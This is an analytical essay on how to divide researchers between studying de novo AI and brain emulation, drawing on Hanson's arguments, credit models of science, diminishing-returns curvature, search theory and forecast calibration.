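The largest ratios of AI builders to emulation builders come from counting everyone in AI but only the most dedicated emulation researchers. If both fields are defined about equally broadly, the ratio is somewhere between 20 and a few hundred to one. Including China would raise it. Funding ratios are larger, but they are a poor guide to research effort because much of the investment in AI buys chips and data centres that serve existing customers.

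For scenario study, Hanson's subject, a ratio of about 100 or 200 is plausible for 2025. This estimate depends heavily on the number of emulation researchers, which is uncertain. If there are two or three rather than five, the ratio doubles. One new research group of ten people would cut it by two-thirds.

Hanson's estimate was probably too high in 2016 if we count only professionals. The number of AI safety staff grew by about 40 per cent a year between 2022 and 2025. If it had grown at that rate since 2016, there would have been about 50 when he wrote. Hanson was then spending much of his time on emulation, so the ratio would have been a few dozen to one. Growth was surely not that steady, but the field would have needed two or three times as many staff for the ratio to reach a hundred to one.

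He was estimating attention, though, which includes people who only read and talk. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he said he was less concerned about the number of academics working on AI risk than about the share of "altruistic mind space" it takes up. He thought that tens or hundreds of thousands of people think about the future as a sideline, and that far too many of them focus on AI risk. He also proposed a milder rule than he had in 2016: effort should start out roughly proportional to each scenario's probability, with some extra for extreme consequences.

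Counting all these people makes a hundredfold gap easy to believe, but it doesn't support his argument from diminishing returns. That argument depends on the smaller count of professionals, because listening to podcasts about AI risk doesn't use up any of the easy results.

### Why thinkers join the crowd

Much of the gap exists because most people expect de novo AI to come first and companies pay well for work on it. Researchers can also test their ideas on today's language models, but nobody can test a claim about ems. Hanson told AI Impacts that useful work on future problems usually starts from concrete designs rather than abstract descriptions. He was criticizing early work on AI risk, which he compared to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. Researchers now have concrete designs to examine for de novo AI but not for emulation. By Hanson's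 own standard, his book on ems came too early, and researchers had a good reason to crowd onto AI after 2019.

Hanson has two explanations for whatever gap remains. In "Idea Talkers Clump" he argued that most thinkers would rather join a crowd than work on something few others do, because the crowd confirms their judgement. They also like to defend a large group against smaller and weaker outsiders. In 2019 he said that academics mainly choose topics that let them show their ability, and neglect others. His example was decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, which he thought had been stuck until people worried about AI risk pushed it in new directions. He said a dozen people might be enough to watch for danger from AI, but such side benefits might justify a hundred.

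This fits emulation well. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson mostly applied standard results from many fields to a new situation. An economist who does that needs wide knowledge and good judgement, but she proves no new theorem, and her colleagues may not see why the work was difficult. She also has no obvious journal to send it to.

The historian who replied to Hanson at Book and Sword shares some of his frustration. The historian doubts that one more opinion will add anything when clever people have argued about a question for 200 years and nobody has found new evidence or methods. But the historian gives better reasons for crowding than status. Authors who write on an accepted topic are more likely to find readers. Parts of ancient history attract a serious contribution only every 20 years or so, and by then the author of the last important article may have forgotten the details, and the one before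 that has retired. Authors also need critics, and the historian cites a saying among cryptographers that anyone can invent a cipher they can't break themselves.

The historian's reasons explain why a researcher wants a few dozen colleagues, but not why she wants a thousand. Nobody has time to read what a thousand people write, so after a certain point new members add little criticism for any one researcher. The need for colleagues might keep a field of one or two people from growing, but it can't explain much of the difference between a field of 30 and one of 1,100. Pay, the odds and perhaps Hanson's bandwagons have to explain the rest.

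Researchers' need for colleagues also creates a coordination problem, separate from status. Suppose 30 AI safety researchers would all happily work on emulation if the other 29 did too. Each would be foolish to start alone, because they would have no readers or critics until the others joined. All 30 may then stay in AI safety, even though they would prefer to move together.

### Credit and the division of scientific work

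Philosophers of science have studied the same problem with simple models of how scientists earn credit. In "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990), Philip Kitcher imagined scientists choosing between a more promising and a less promising method for finding the structure of an important molecule. Each additional person makes a method more likely to work, but helps less than the person before. To maximize the chance that somebody finds the structure, the community will often want a few people on the weaker method. But if each scientist picks the method that is more likely to work, they all pick the same one.

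Kitcher pointed out that a scientific community can divide its work between methods better when its members want fame than when they care only about backing the right method. If everyone who worked on the successful method shares the credit, each person's share shrinks as more people join. At some point an ambitious scientist would rather take a chance on the weaker method, where she would share the credit with few people.

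Michael Strevens took this further in "The Role of the Priority Rule in Science" (2003). He asked why scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, even if a rival worked just as hard and as well and would have made it a week later. His answer was that a discovery usually benefits society only once. If a second success adds nothing, the weaker project is useful only when the stronger one fails, so it should get fewer people than it would if every success had its own value. Giving all the credit to the first finisher draws people away from the weaker project, because it gets no credit when the stronger one beats it.

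### An example with twenty researchers

Suppose 20 researchers can work on project A or project B. If *n* people work on A, it succeeds with probability 0.8*n*/(*n* + 4). With four people, its chance is 40 per cent, and adding more people can never raise it above 80 per cent. With the same number of people, B is half as likely to succeed. The projects succeed or fail independently, and if both succeed, each is equally likely to finish first.

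The first team to succeed wins a prize and divides it equally among its members. The last two columns give the share of the prize that each member can expect on average:

| People on B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds | Expected share, each person on A | Expected share, each person on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 0% | 66.7% | 3.3% | none |
| 1 | 66.1% | 8.0% | 68.8% | 3.3% | 5.4% |
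| 2 | 65.5% | 13.3% | 70.1% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 17.1% | 70.8% | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 64.0% | 20.0% | 71.2% | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 63.2% | 22.2% | 71.3% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| 6 | 62.2% | 24.0% | 71.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |

The best division puts five people on B, though six is almost as good. If the researchers ignore the prize and all join the project that is more likely to succeed, nobody works on B, and the chance that at least one project succeeds is 66.7 per cent instead of 71.3 per cent.

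The prize corrects most of this. When all 20 people work on A, each can expect 3.3 per cent of the prize. The first person to move to B can expect 5.4 per cent, because she would not have to share the prize if she won. A second and a third person also gain by moving. A fourth would lose by moving, because she can expect 3.5 per cent on A and only 3.4 per cent on B. B therefore ends up with three people, two fewer than would be best. The chance of at least one success is then 70.8 per cent, so this split achieves nearly nine-tenths of the possible gain.

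B still has too few people because each researcher considers her share of the prize, not how much she improves a team's chance of success. The seventeenth person on A raises its chance of success by less than one percentage point. As the fourth person on B, she would raise B's chance by almost three points. But she can expect about the same reward either way, because a winning team divides the prize equally, however little the last member contributed.

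The example also shows Strevens's point that rewarding only the first finisher moves people towards A, which is the right direction when only the first success matters. If a second success were as valuable as the first, the best division would put eight people on B instead of five. If both teams could win a full prize, five people would choose B instead of three. Whether one team or both can win, though, equal sharing puts too few people on B.

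### When a reward for being first helps emulation

The prize draws someone to B in this example because a single person has a real chance of success there. With 19 people left on A, a newcomer to B gains by moving if her chance of success is above about 5 per cent. If A were more crowded, an even lower chance would be enough, because her share on A would be smaller. With hundreds of thousands of people working on AI, we might expect competition for fame to lead many of them to work on emulation.

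But one person, or even ten, would have practically no chance of emulating a human brain, since the work needs thousands of microscopes and a long series of animal experiments. Zanichelli and colleagues write that the field is so small that one person joining or leaving can change its course. That may well be true, but changing a field's course isn't enough to win the race to human-level AI. Nobody gains by moving first unless many others are sure to follow, so here the prize can't set off the kind of movement it did among the 20 researchers.

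Scientists can still win credit for smaller steps. The teams that mapped the fruit fly's brain made a discovery that counts even if nobody ever emulates a human brain. The chance to be first draws people to these steps, and probably explains why emulation research has as many contributors as it does. But it gives nobody a reason to choose the steps that matter most for emulation if other neuroscientists find them dull.

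Scenario study fits the model even less well, because it has no clear finish. Nobody can say who described the em economy correctly until there is one, and if AGI arrives first, nobody may ever find out. Hanson still won credit for opening up the subject, and people who discuss ems use his word for them and argue with his book. But only the first author can get that credit. Anyone who wrote a second book on ems would have to explain how it differed from Hanson's, and critics could still say she had chosen the wrong scenario. Credit for being first can therefore draw one researcher to a neglected scenario, but it does little to attract more.

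Researchers on the more popular scenario may even get more credit as their numbers grow. A paper on AI governance now has hundreds of professional readers who might cite it, and each new researcher adds another. If researchers care more about having readers than about being first, a larger crowd attracts them. Kitcher's correction then fails, and people keep joining the crowd long after they could have contributed more elsewhere. A funder who wanted more people to study emulation would have to pay them for the work itself, and would probably do better to hire ten at once than one at a time, so that they could argue with each other.

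## How to divide effort when the odds are known

Hanson claimed that the ideal division of researchers between scenarios is more even than the odds, but he later withdrew this in a note at the end of *Idea Talkers Clump*, writing, "Never mind about effort less proportional than chances". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who then worked on research priorities at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had reminded him that if value grows with the logarithm of effort, the best effort on each scenario is proportional to its probability.

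Hanson did not withdraw his claim about the next researcher. Both claims depend on how fast research returns diminish.

### The best split of a fixed number of researchers

Suppose a planner has a fixed number of researchers and knows the odds. De novo AI will come first with probability *p*₁ and emulation with probability *p*₂. She puts *a*₁ people on de novo AI and *a*₂ on emulation. Their work is worth *u*(*a*₁) if de novo AI comes first and *u*(*a*₂) if emulation does, and work on the scenario that doesn't happen is worth nothing. She wants the highest expected value:

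*p*₁*u*(*a*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*a*₂)

Write *u*′(*a*) for the value that one more researcher adds when *a* people already study a scenario. If the planner moves someone from de novo AI to emulation, she loses *p*₁*u*′(*a*₁) and gains *p*₂*u*′(*a*₂). As long as the gain is larger than the loss, she should keep moving people. If it's smaller, she should move people back. The best split is therefore the one at which the two are equal:

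*p*₁*u*′(*a*₁) = *p*₂*u*′(*a*₂)

To get numbers out of this, we need to assume something about how returns diminish. A convenient assumption is that the value of the next researcher falls as *a*^(−η). The number η (eta) is the curvature, and a higher η means that returns diminish faster. Each doubling of the field divides the value of the next researcher by 2^η. Putting this into the equation and rearranging gives the best split:

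*a*₁/*a*₂ = (*p*₁/*p*₂)^(1/η)

If de novo AI is 100 times as likely as emulation, the best split is:

| Curvature | How total value grows | Next researcher's value after the field doubles | Best split | Emulation's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1/2 | As the square root of effort | 71% of what it was | 10,000 to 1 | 0.01% |
| η = 1 | As the logarithm of effort | 50% | 100 to 1 | 1% |
| η = 2 | Towards a ceiling, with the shortfall halving at each doubling | 25% | 10 to 1 | 9% |

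Hanson argued that diminishing returns favor a more even division, but returns diminish in every row of this table. Emulation's share of the effort exceeds its probability only if η is above 1, meaning that returns diminish faster than logarithmically. With the square root that Sandberg used, its share is far below its probability, because 1/η is 2 and the planner divides effort in the ratio of the squared odds.

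### Break-even odds for the next researcher

The next researcher takes the existing numbers as given. Suppose *R* times as many people study de novo AI as study emulation. Her work on emulation, if emulation comes first, would then be *R*^η times as valuable as her work on de novo AI would be if de novo AI comes first. The two choices are equally good at the break-even odds, when de novo AI is exactly *R*^η times as likely as emulation to come first. If it is less than *R*^η times as likely, she should choose emulation.

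When one scenario gets 100 times as much effort as the other, the break-even odds are 10 to 1 if η is 1/2, 100 to 1 if η is 1, and 10,000 to 1 if η is 2. Hanson compared a hundredfold gap in attention with odds he thought were well below 100 to 1, and concluded that emulation deserved more work. His comparison is correct only if η is 1, because otherwise the break-even odds differ from the effort ratio.

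In the same post, he offered a ten-to-one bet in which he would receive $1,000 if ems came first and pay $100 if other AI did. He would expect to profit only if he gave ems better than one chance in eleven. At odds of 10 to 1 against ems and a hundredfold gap, his advice to the next researcher holds for any η above 1/2, which leaves him some room for error.

The odds look longer now, between 10 to 1 and 100 to 1, and Metaculus's 3 per cent works out at about 32 to 1. The effort ratio for scenario study is probably 100 or 200, but could be as low as 20. For each combination, this table gives the curvature above which the next researcher does more good on emulation:

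| People on de novo AI for each person on emulation | Odds of 10 to 1 | Odds of 32 to 1 | Odds of 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.77 | 1.16 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.87 |

If returns are logarithmic, emulation wins or ties in every case except when the lowest effort ratio is combined with either of the two longer odds. If returns follow the square root, emulation wins at odds of 10 to 1 with the highest effort ratio, ties at the same odds with a ratio of 100, and loses in every other case.

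The number of extra people that emulation should get depends even more heavily on η. If 500 researchers work on de novo AI and 5 on emulation, and the odds are 32 to 1 in favor of de novo AI, then with logarithmic returns (η = 1) the best number on emulation is 15, so ten people should move. With η = 2, the best number is 76. With square-root returns (η = 1/2), it is half a person, so even the current five are too many.

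These ratios count the people working today, but returns diminish with a field's accumulated work. If the number of people in AI safety outside technical research had always grown as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025, they would have done about 1,200 years of work by the end of 2025. If five people had studied emulation every year since the 2008 roadmap, they would have done 90 years of work. That ratio of 13 to 1 is lower than the odds of 32 to 1, so with logarithmic returns the next researcher should choose de novo AI.

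Future work also counts. Cotton-Barratt points out that research nobody does now will often get done later, so a newcomer's contribution is partly to make results arrive sooner. If 500 people in AI safety and 5 in emulation carried on for another ten years, the totals would reach 6,200 and 140 person-years, a ratio of 44. The ratio would be higher still if AI safety kept growing while emulation did not. An effort ratio of 100 is therefore reasonable only for someone who expects the present imbalance to last a long time.

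### How fast research returns diminish

Cotton-Barratt proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for areas with many different problems, such as a research field. He meant it as a good first approximation, like Moore's law for computer chips.

Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, derived logarithmic returns to effort from the mix of easy and hard problems in a field. Suppose difficulty is spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, so that a field has about as many problems that take ten days as take a hundred days or a thousand. Suppose also that hard problems are no more useful to solve than easy ones. Researchers who solve the easiest first will get about the same total benefit from each group, but each group takes ten times as much work as the one before. Every tenfold increase in effort therefore adds about the same benefit.

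The result doesn't depend much on the order in which researchers choose problems. If they know each problem's difficulty and benefit, and start with those offering the most benefit for their difficulty, returns are still roughly logarithmic over a wide range. If they know neither and work on everything at once, returns diminish somewhat more slowly. Cotton-Barratt modelled this second case with 100 equally useful problems, each 5 per cent harder than the last. When total effort rose from 200 units to 1,000, the value of further effort fell to about a quarter of its earlier level, compared with a fifth under logarithmic returns. That corresponds to an η of about 0.86.

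Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, η fell to about a half. Cotton-Barratt doubted that this happens much in practice. In his example, effort becomes more concentrated because fewer problems are left, but in most real fields researchers find new questions as they answer old ones. With 200 problems instead of 100, the distortion over the same range nearly disappeared.

Some historical evidence also suggests that returns to research are logarithmic. In *Scientific Progress* (1978), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that scientists had made first-rate discoveries at a steady rate while the resources of science grew exponentially. If each doubling of resources takes about the same time and brings the same number of discoveries, returns are logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt found a similar pattern in new American medicines, where spending grew exponentially but approvals did not speed up.

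Neither case is conclusive. Cotton-Barratt himself says it's unclear whether drug companies are running out of easy discoveries or something else is slowing them down. Rescher's count depends on which discoveries people call "first-rate", and they may reserve that label for the best few of any period, much as committees award the same number of prizes each year. The count would then rise steadily even if research were getting more productive.

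Cotton-Barratt also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but closer to its square root in new fields. Cotton-Barratt isn't sure that counting contributors is a good way to measure progress. If it is, the finding matters here, because emulation is a new field of study and de novo AI no longer is.

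Suppose that returns to studying either scenario grow with the square root of the number of researchers up to 50, and with the logarithm after that. The value of the next researcher then falls by a factor of about 3.2 as a field grows from 5 people to 50, and by a further factor of 10 as it grows from 50 to 500. The break-even odds for a hundredfold gap are therefore about 32 to 1 instead of 100 to 1. That happens to match the Metaculus forecast, so the next researcher would do about equally well on either scenario. The figure of 50 is arbitrary, but any early period of slowly diminishing returns weakens Hanson's case, because it makes the first few people on emulation less valuable relative to later researchers.

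Returns could also diminish faster than logarithmically. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a thinker who can tell which lines of inquiry are promising and pursues the best first. If their promise varies by many orders of magnitude, she soon makes most of the progress available, and her total approaches a limit. For a long time, her progress looks much like a logarithm. The model largely assumes its conclusion, as the post acknowledges, because it starts with a few lines of inquiry that are much better than the rest.

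Another post on the same forum, *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, connects η to a question that researchers might be able to answer. If they do every project above some standard of value for effort and then halve that standard, how much does the total amount of work grow? If the best opportunities follow a power law, the answer determines η. If the total quadruples, η is 1/2. If it doubles, η is 1, and if it grows by only 41 per cent, η is 2. Someone who knows the literature on emulation could try to list the projects that would be half as useful as *The Age of Em* and see how long the list is.

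The post also reports that Open Philanthropy used an η of 0.375 in 2021 to model the returns to giving money through GiveWell, which recommends charities, and that it treats returns to its own grants as logarithmic by default. The 0.375 figure comes from funding things like health programmes, which a charity can repeat in the next district. Repeating a scenario study gains less, so the logarithmic model is probably the better guide. In the replies under the post, someone who is evidently Cotton-Barratt made a similar distinction. Problems of evenly spread difficulty seemed to him a natural model for important breakthroughs, but he thought a funder may face a power law, because money can buy an almost unlimited amount of mediocre research.

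None of this evidence comes from scenario study. An η between 1/2 and slightly above 1 seems reasonable, with logarithmic returns as the best single guess. This range supports Hanson's decision to withdraw his claim about the ideal division. It also casts some doubt on his advice to the next researcher, because several of the break-even curvatures in the table fall inside the range.

### What search theory implies for very small fields

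If η is 1 or more, the formula makes the first unit of work on any scenario infinitely valuable, as a commenter on the power-law post pointed out. A planner who took this literally would have to assign somebody to every scenario she could think of, including an alien invasion with a one-in-a-billion chance. In reality, the first research on a subject has limited value, and allowing for that changes the rule for dividing effort.

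The mathematics already existed in search theory, a quite different field. *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (De Guenin, 1961) describes the field's basic problem as dividing a fixed amount of searching to maximise the chance of finding an object. The mathematician Bernard Koopman had already solved a central case. *The Theory of Search* (Koopman, 1957) completed his three-part account of the subject, which he had also covered in a confidential report, *Search and Screening*.

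*Search strategy in a complex and dynamic environment* (Ivić, Crnković and colleagues, 2020) uses Koopman's solution to plan a search for the wreckage of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which disappeared in 2014. An aircraft may fly over the right patch of sea and still miss the debris, so searchers often have to cover the same place again. If they put effort *c* into the right place, they find the debris with probability 1 − *e*^(−*c*). Each further pass adds less, because it can only find what the earlier passes missed. Even the first pass has limited value, so some places aren't worth searching until more effort is available. Koopman's best plan starts with the likeliest places and adds less likely ones as effort grows.

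To apply this to scenarios, suppose that *a* researchers discover a share 1 − *e*^(−*a*/*k*) of everything useful that there is to learn about a scenario. Here *k* is a measure of the size of the subject: *k* researchers discover about 63 per cent of it, and 2*k* researchers about 86 per cent. The planner again makes the last researcher equally valuable on both scenarios, so *p*₁*e*^(−*a*₁/*k*) = *p*₂*e*^(−*a*₂/*k*). Taking logarithms gives:

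*a*₁ − *a*₂ = *k* ln(*p*₁/*p*₂)

The best split gives the likelier scenario a fixed lead in researchers over the less likely one. The planner assigns everyone to the likelier scenario until it has that lead, then divides any additional researchers equally between the two.

At odds of 100 to 1 the lead is 4.6*k*, so the planner assigns no one to emulation until her researchers have discovered 99 per cent of what there is to learn about de novo AI. If she has 10*k* researchers in all, she puts 7.3*k* on de novo AI and 2.7*k*, or 27 per cent, on emulation. Emulation gets no researchers below the threshold, but it gets more than its share of the probability once the community is slightly larger than the threshold. Hanson's claim that effort should be more even than the odds is therefore true here for a large research community and false for a small one.

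With 505 researchers and odds of 32 to 1, the best split depends on *k*. Emulation should get 166 people if *k* is 50, 79 if it is 100, and none if it is 150. Nobody knows which value is closest, but 500 people have probably not come close to exhausting the useful research on de novo AI. Companies keep releasing new systems to study, and the institutions that might govern those systems are changing. That suggests *k* is large for de novo AI, in which case emulation should get no one under this model.

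But the two subjects need not be the same size. Hanson saw sharply diminishing returns within a single book, so perhaps a few people can learn most of what can usefully be said about ems in advance. Suppose that *k* is 5 for emulation and 200 for de novo AI, and that complete knowledge of either would be equally valuable if that scenario came first. At odds of 32 to 1, about 13 of the 505 researchers should study emulation. Assigning a few people to a small subject can be worthwhile even at long odds, because they would cover most of it. Hanson's experience is better evidence for such a small group than for the much larger effort he originally called for.

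It is uncertain how well the exponential curve fits research. De Guenin thought it fairly realistic for many military searches but saw definite drawbacks in other uses. For scenario study, the main drawback is that the curve implies a fixed amount to discover, while new technology keeps adding questions. The curve still shows why diminishing returns alone don't justify recommending some work on every scenario.

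Koopman also showed, as Ivić and colleagues explain, that searchers have the same chance of success whether they plan one stage at a time or plan everything at the start. After each unsuccessful stage, they update the probabilities and work out the best use of the next block of effort. Similarly, if the odds stay the same and returns always diminish, a funder can reach the best overall division by hiring each new researcher wherever that person adds most. If she has already put too many people on one scenario, she may have to wait until the total number of researchers has grown enough to justify that many.

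### Critical mass

Hiring one researcher at a time stops working if the first few people on a subject achieve little alone. A funder who looked only at the next hire would never start, even if the twelfth researcher would add a lot.

Hanson saw little evidence of this in scenario study, but the historian at Book and Sword gives a reason to expect some of it. Even a simple question usually involves more knowledge than one person can grasp, and people often make progress by combining ideas from several fields. Studying ems requires at least neuroscience, computing, economics and psychology.

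If emulation research needs a minimum number of people to be useful, the choice is closer to all or nothing. With 505 researchers, logarithmic returns and odds of 100 to 1, the formula gives 5 people for emulation. Suppose the minimum is 12. The planner must then assign either nobody or at least 12. Moving 12 people to emulation reduces the de novo AI workforce by about 2 per cent, and de novo AI is the scenario that will almost certainly happen. The work on emulation has about one chance in a hundred of being useful.

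The move is worthwhile only if the dozen people's work would help at least as much, if emulation came first, as an elevenfold growth in the de novo field, say from 45 people to 500, would help if de novo AI came first. That is a demanding test, though a new field might pass it. At odds of 32 to 1 the test is much easier, because the work need only match the gain from slightly more than doubling the de novo field.

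The need for a critical mass therefore favours concentrating effort, especially when there are many scenarios. If a planner spread 505 people evenly over a hundred scenarios, each scenario would get about five people. If a group needs at least 12 people to do useful work, none of these groups could do any. The planner could fill at most 42 groups of that size. In the simplest version of Hanson's argument, every scenario with a 1 per cent chance deserves a book, which avoids this problem only if one author can write a useful book.

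Hanson's book is some evidence that one author can produce results without a dozen colleagues, and other people have discussed it for a decade. Anyone who joins the subject now can also build on the book and the roadmap, which already provide much of the groundwork. A threshold of two or three people who criticise each other's work seems more plausible than one of 12.

### Weighting by what is at stake

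So far we have assumed that work on each scenario is equally valuable if that scenario happens. But research on a scenario is worth more if the scenario would affect many more lives, or if early analysis could do more to improve it. The planner can account for this by multiplying each probability by a weight *w*, so that effort is proportional to (*pw*)^(1/η).

The value of research on a scenario affects the best division of effort exactly as much as the scenario's probability does. Suppose research on de novo AI would be ten times as valuable if de novo AI came first as research on emulation would be if emulation came first. If de novo AI has a hundred times as many researchers and returns are logarithmic, the break-even odds in favor of de novo AI fall from 100:1 to 10:1. At odds of 32:1, the next researcher should then work on de novo AI, and the best number of people on emulation falls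 from 15 to about 2.

Hanson told AI Impacts that effort should be proportional to probability, with some extra for extreme consequences. This is the logarithmic case with a weight, so it fits the note he had added to his blog post. But he was reluctant to give the consequences much influence at the start, and would shift a little effort only after people had explored a scenario enough to judge how extreme it is. He thought the right weight combines how extreme the outcome is with how much influence early thinkers would have at each step towards it. Multiplying several such guesses gives a very uncertain answer.

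This caution makes sense for a scenario that nobody has examined, but it's harder to apply to these two because people have already studied both for a long time. Many people who study AI risk think that de novo AI could escape human control and kill everyone, which would give that scenario a very large weight. The interviewers suggested to Hanson that AI may be the only known danger that could destroy everything of value, and he called this hyperbole. He said that human values have changed enormously over time, and that our descendants could drift just as far from what we care about even if they were not machines.

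If Hanson is right, the two scenarios deserve similar weights. But people would have time to respond to drift over many generations, and they would not have time to respond to an AI that killed everyone. Someone who gives even a modest probability to that outcome has a good reason to weight de novo AI more heavily, as long as they think early research could help prevent it. With a hundredfold gap, logarithmic returns and odds of 32 to 1, any weight above about three is enough to change the advice.

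The weight should also reflect how much researchers can learn about each scenario. In his review of *The Age of Em* on aleph.se, Sandberg recalls Hanson's argument that neuroscience and economics limit what an em society could be like, making it somewhat more predictable than a world with de novo AI. If a year of work on ems produced three times as much reliable knowledge as a year of work on de novo AI, that would triple the break-even odds and cancel a threefold difference in stakes. The advantage of studying ems was probably larger in 2016, when nobody could study today's language models.

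### What a wrong division costs

With so many uncertain inputs, a planner will probably choose the wrong split. Sandberg's square-root model gives some idea of how much that matters. In its simplest version, the planner divides one unit of effort between two scenarios. Sandberg drew the odds at random many times, with every probability between 0 and 1 equally likely, and let the planner see them before dividing her effort.

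| Rule | Average value |
|---|---|
| Split evenly, whatever the odds | 0.71 |
| Put everything on the likelier scenario | 0.75 |
| Split in proportion to the probabilities | 0.80 |
| Split in proportion to their squares, which is best | 0.81 |

The proportional rule is not the best one for square-root returns, but it achieves nearly as much. The best rule would need about 97 per cent of the effort to produce the same average value. It would need only 76 per cent to match an even split. Any split that leans towards the likelier scenario beats an even one whenever that scenario happens, which is about three-quarters of the time.

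Sandberg expected the differences to be even smaller if returns were logarithmic. That is true on average for an even split, which would do as well as the best rule would with about 82 per cent of the effort, but not for putting everything on the likelier scenario. If a scenario that had received no effort happened, logarithmic returns would make the loss infinite, which is another sign that returns can't be logarithmic near zero effort.

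Sandberg's average also covers mostly mild odds, since in half the cases the likelier scenario is at most three times as likely as the other. At odds of 100 to 1 and with square-root returns, an even split is worth only 0.71, while the best split is worth 0.99. But if the planner gives emulation 1 per cent of the effort when the ideal is 0.01 per cent, she still loses only about 0.4 per cent of the value.

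The current split of researchers between the two scenarios probably doesn't waste much effort either. With logarithmic returns, equal stakes and odds of 32 to 1, moving ten of the 505 researchers from de novo AI to emulation would make the split optimal. The gain would be about the same as hiring seven more people and dividing them in the old proportions, which is small for the field but large for a change involving so few people. The first of the ten to move would be about three times as useful on emulation as on de novo AI.

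## How to divide effort when the odds are uncertain

A planner who knows the odds should divide effort in proportion to the probabilities if returns grow with the logarithm of effort, and in proportion to the squares of the probabilities if returns grow with its square root. But nobody knows the odds of emulation against de novo AI. In the rest of his aleph.se post, Sandberg looked at what a planner should do when her probabilities are partly or wholly wrong.

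### When the estimates are worthless

In Sandberg's simulations, the planner gives each scenario a share of her effort proportional to her estimate of its probability raised to a power α. Every scenario gets the same share if α is 0, the shares match her estimates if α is 1, and higher values concentrate her effort further on the scenarios she thinks most likely. Returns again grow with the square root of effort. Sandberg averaged the results over many random draws, once with two scenarios and once with 100.

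In the worst case, her estimates are pure noise. They look like real probabilities but have no connection with the true ones. The average results under his assumptions are:

| Rule | Two scenarios, estimates are noise | 100 scenarios, estimates are noise | 100 scenarios, odds known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split evenly (α = 0) | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| In proportion to the estimates (α = 1) | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
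| In proportion to their squares (α = 2) | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Everything on the scenario with the highest estimate | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

If the probability estimates are worthless, an even split of effort is best. Favouring one scenario would then be a random choice, and because returns diminish, the planner would lose more by favouring the wrong one than she would gain by favouring the right one.

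A mild lean loses little, though, because with 100 scenarios an even split puts only 1 per cent of the effort on the one that happens. Someone who puts everything on one scenario at random gets nothing 99 times out of 100, and the other time does ten times as well as someone who splits evenly. Sandberg compares this to a pundit who studies the wrong things for most of a career and wins great praise the one time the right scenario comes up.

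### Partly right estimates

Sandberg then made each estimate a weighted average of the true probability, with weight β, and a random number drawn in the same way, with weight 1 − β. When β was one half, the best power was about 2, the same as when the planner knows the odds. Over the whole range of β, he found that the best power was roughly 4β.

That fit can't hold for every β. At β = 1 the estimates are exactly right, and the best power for square-root returns is 2, but the fit gives 4. They differ because β doesn't measure whether the estimates are calibrated, which is what matters. A forecaster is calibrated if the things she gives a 10 per cent chance happen about one time in ten, the things she gives a 60 per cent chance happen about six times in ten, and so on.

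The half-and-half estimate is perfectly calibrated. Suppose it comes to 80 per cent. The truth might be 70 and the noise 90, or the reverse, and these are equally likely because both numbers come from the same distribution. The same is true of every other pair that averages 80. So the truth is 80 per cent on average, and the planner can use the estimate without adjusting it.

If β, the share of truth in the planner's estimate, is below one half, the estimate is overconfident. With two scenarios and β = 1/4, an estimate of 30 per cent is uninformative, because the true probability averages 50 per cent. The best power is then well below 2. If β is above one half, the estimates are slightly underconfident. At β = 3/4, when the planner's estimate is 35 per cent, the true probability averages 30 per cent, so she should favour the likelier scenario more strongly than usual, with a power of about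 2.7. As β approaches 1, the best power falls back to 2.

The same reasoning applies to any calibrated estimate, however little evidence it rests on. If scenarios to which the planner gives 3 per cent happen 3 per cent of the time, the expected value of her effort is the same as if she knew the chance to be 3 per cent. She should therefore follow the known-odds rule, and uncertainty alone is no reason to spread her effort more widely. A calibrated person who knew nothing about two scenarios would give each of them 50 per cent, and the known-odds rule would then give her an even split. In Sandberg's noise case, an even split is best because his planner is confident about things she knows nothing about.

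So uncertainty supports Hanson's advice only if forecasters are overconfident. Suppose they put the odds against emulation at 32 to 1, roughly the Metaculus figure, but exaggerate, so that the real odds are only some power of the stated ones:

| Power | Real odds | Emulation's best share, logarithmic returns | Emulation's best share, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (calibrated) | 32 to 1 | 3.0% | 0.1% |
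| 3/4 | 13 to 1 | 6.9% | 0.5% |
| 1/2 | 5.7 to 1 | 15% | 3.0% |
| 0 (pure noise) | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |

With logarithmic returns, the ideal division of effort is more even than the stated odds if forecasters exaggerate those odds at all. With square-root returns, it is more even only if forecasters are so overconfident that the real odds are below the square root of the stated odds.

### How good the forecasts are

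Forecasts of whether emulation or AGI will arrive first are clearly better than noise, because evidence from different fields supports them. Emulation needs a scan of a human brain, and nobody has finished scanning a mouse's. The people most hopeful about emulation still put it decades away, and most developments in AI since 2016 have made AGI more likely to arrive first.

Estimates of the odds vary widely, even among colleagues who have discussed them. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) reports an informal survey at the Future of Humanity Institute, in which eight researchers, after a discussion, estimated how likely human-level AI was within 20 years compared with the 50 years after that. The median ratio was 0.22, but the answers varied tenfold, from 0.17 to 1.7.

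The answers also depend on the wording. Hanson told AI Impacts about a survey that asked when computers would be able to do nearly everything and when most people would lose their jobs. The dates people gave for job loss were about twice as far in the future. He thinks people are overconfident about distant, abstract things because they trust simple theories and forget the messy details. But his own method, asking researchers how far their field had come, led to a forecast that AI would take centuries, which looks much worse today than the vague guesses he distrusted.

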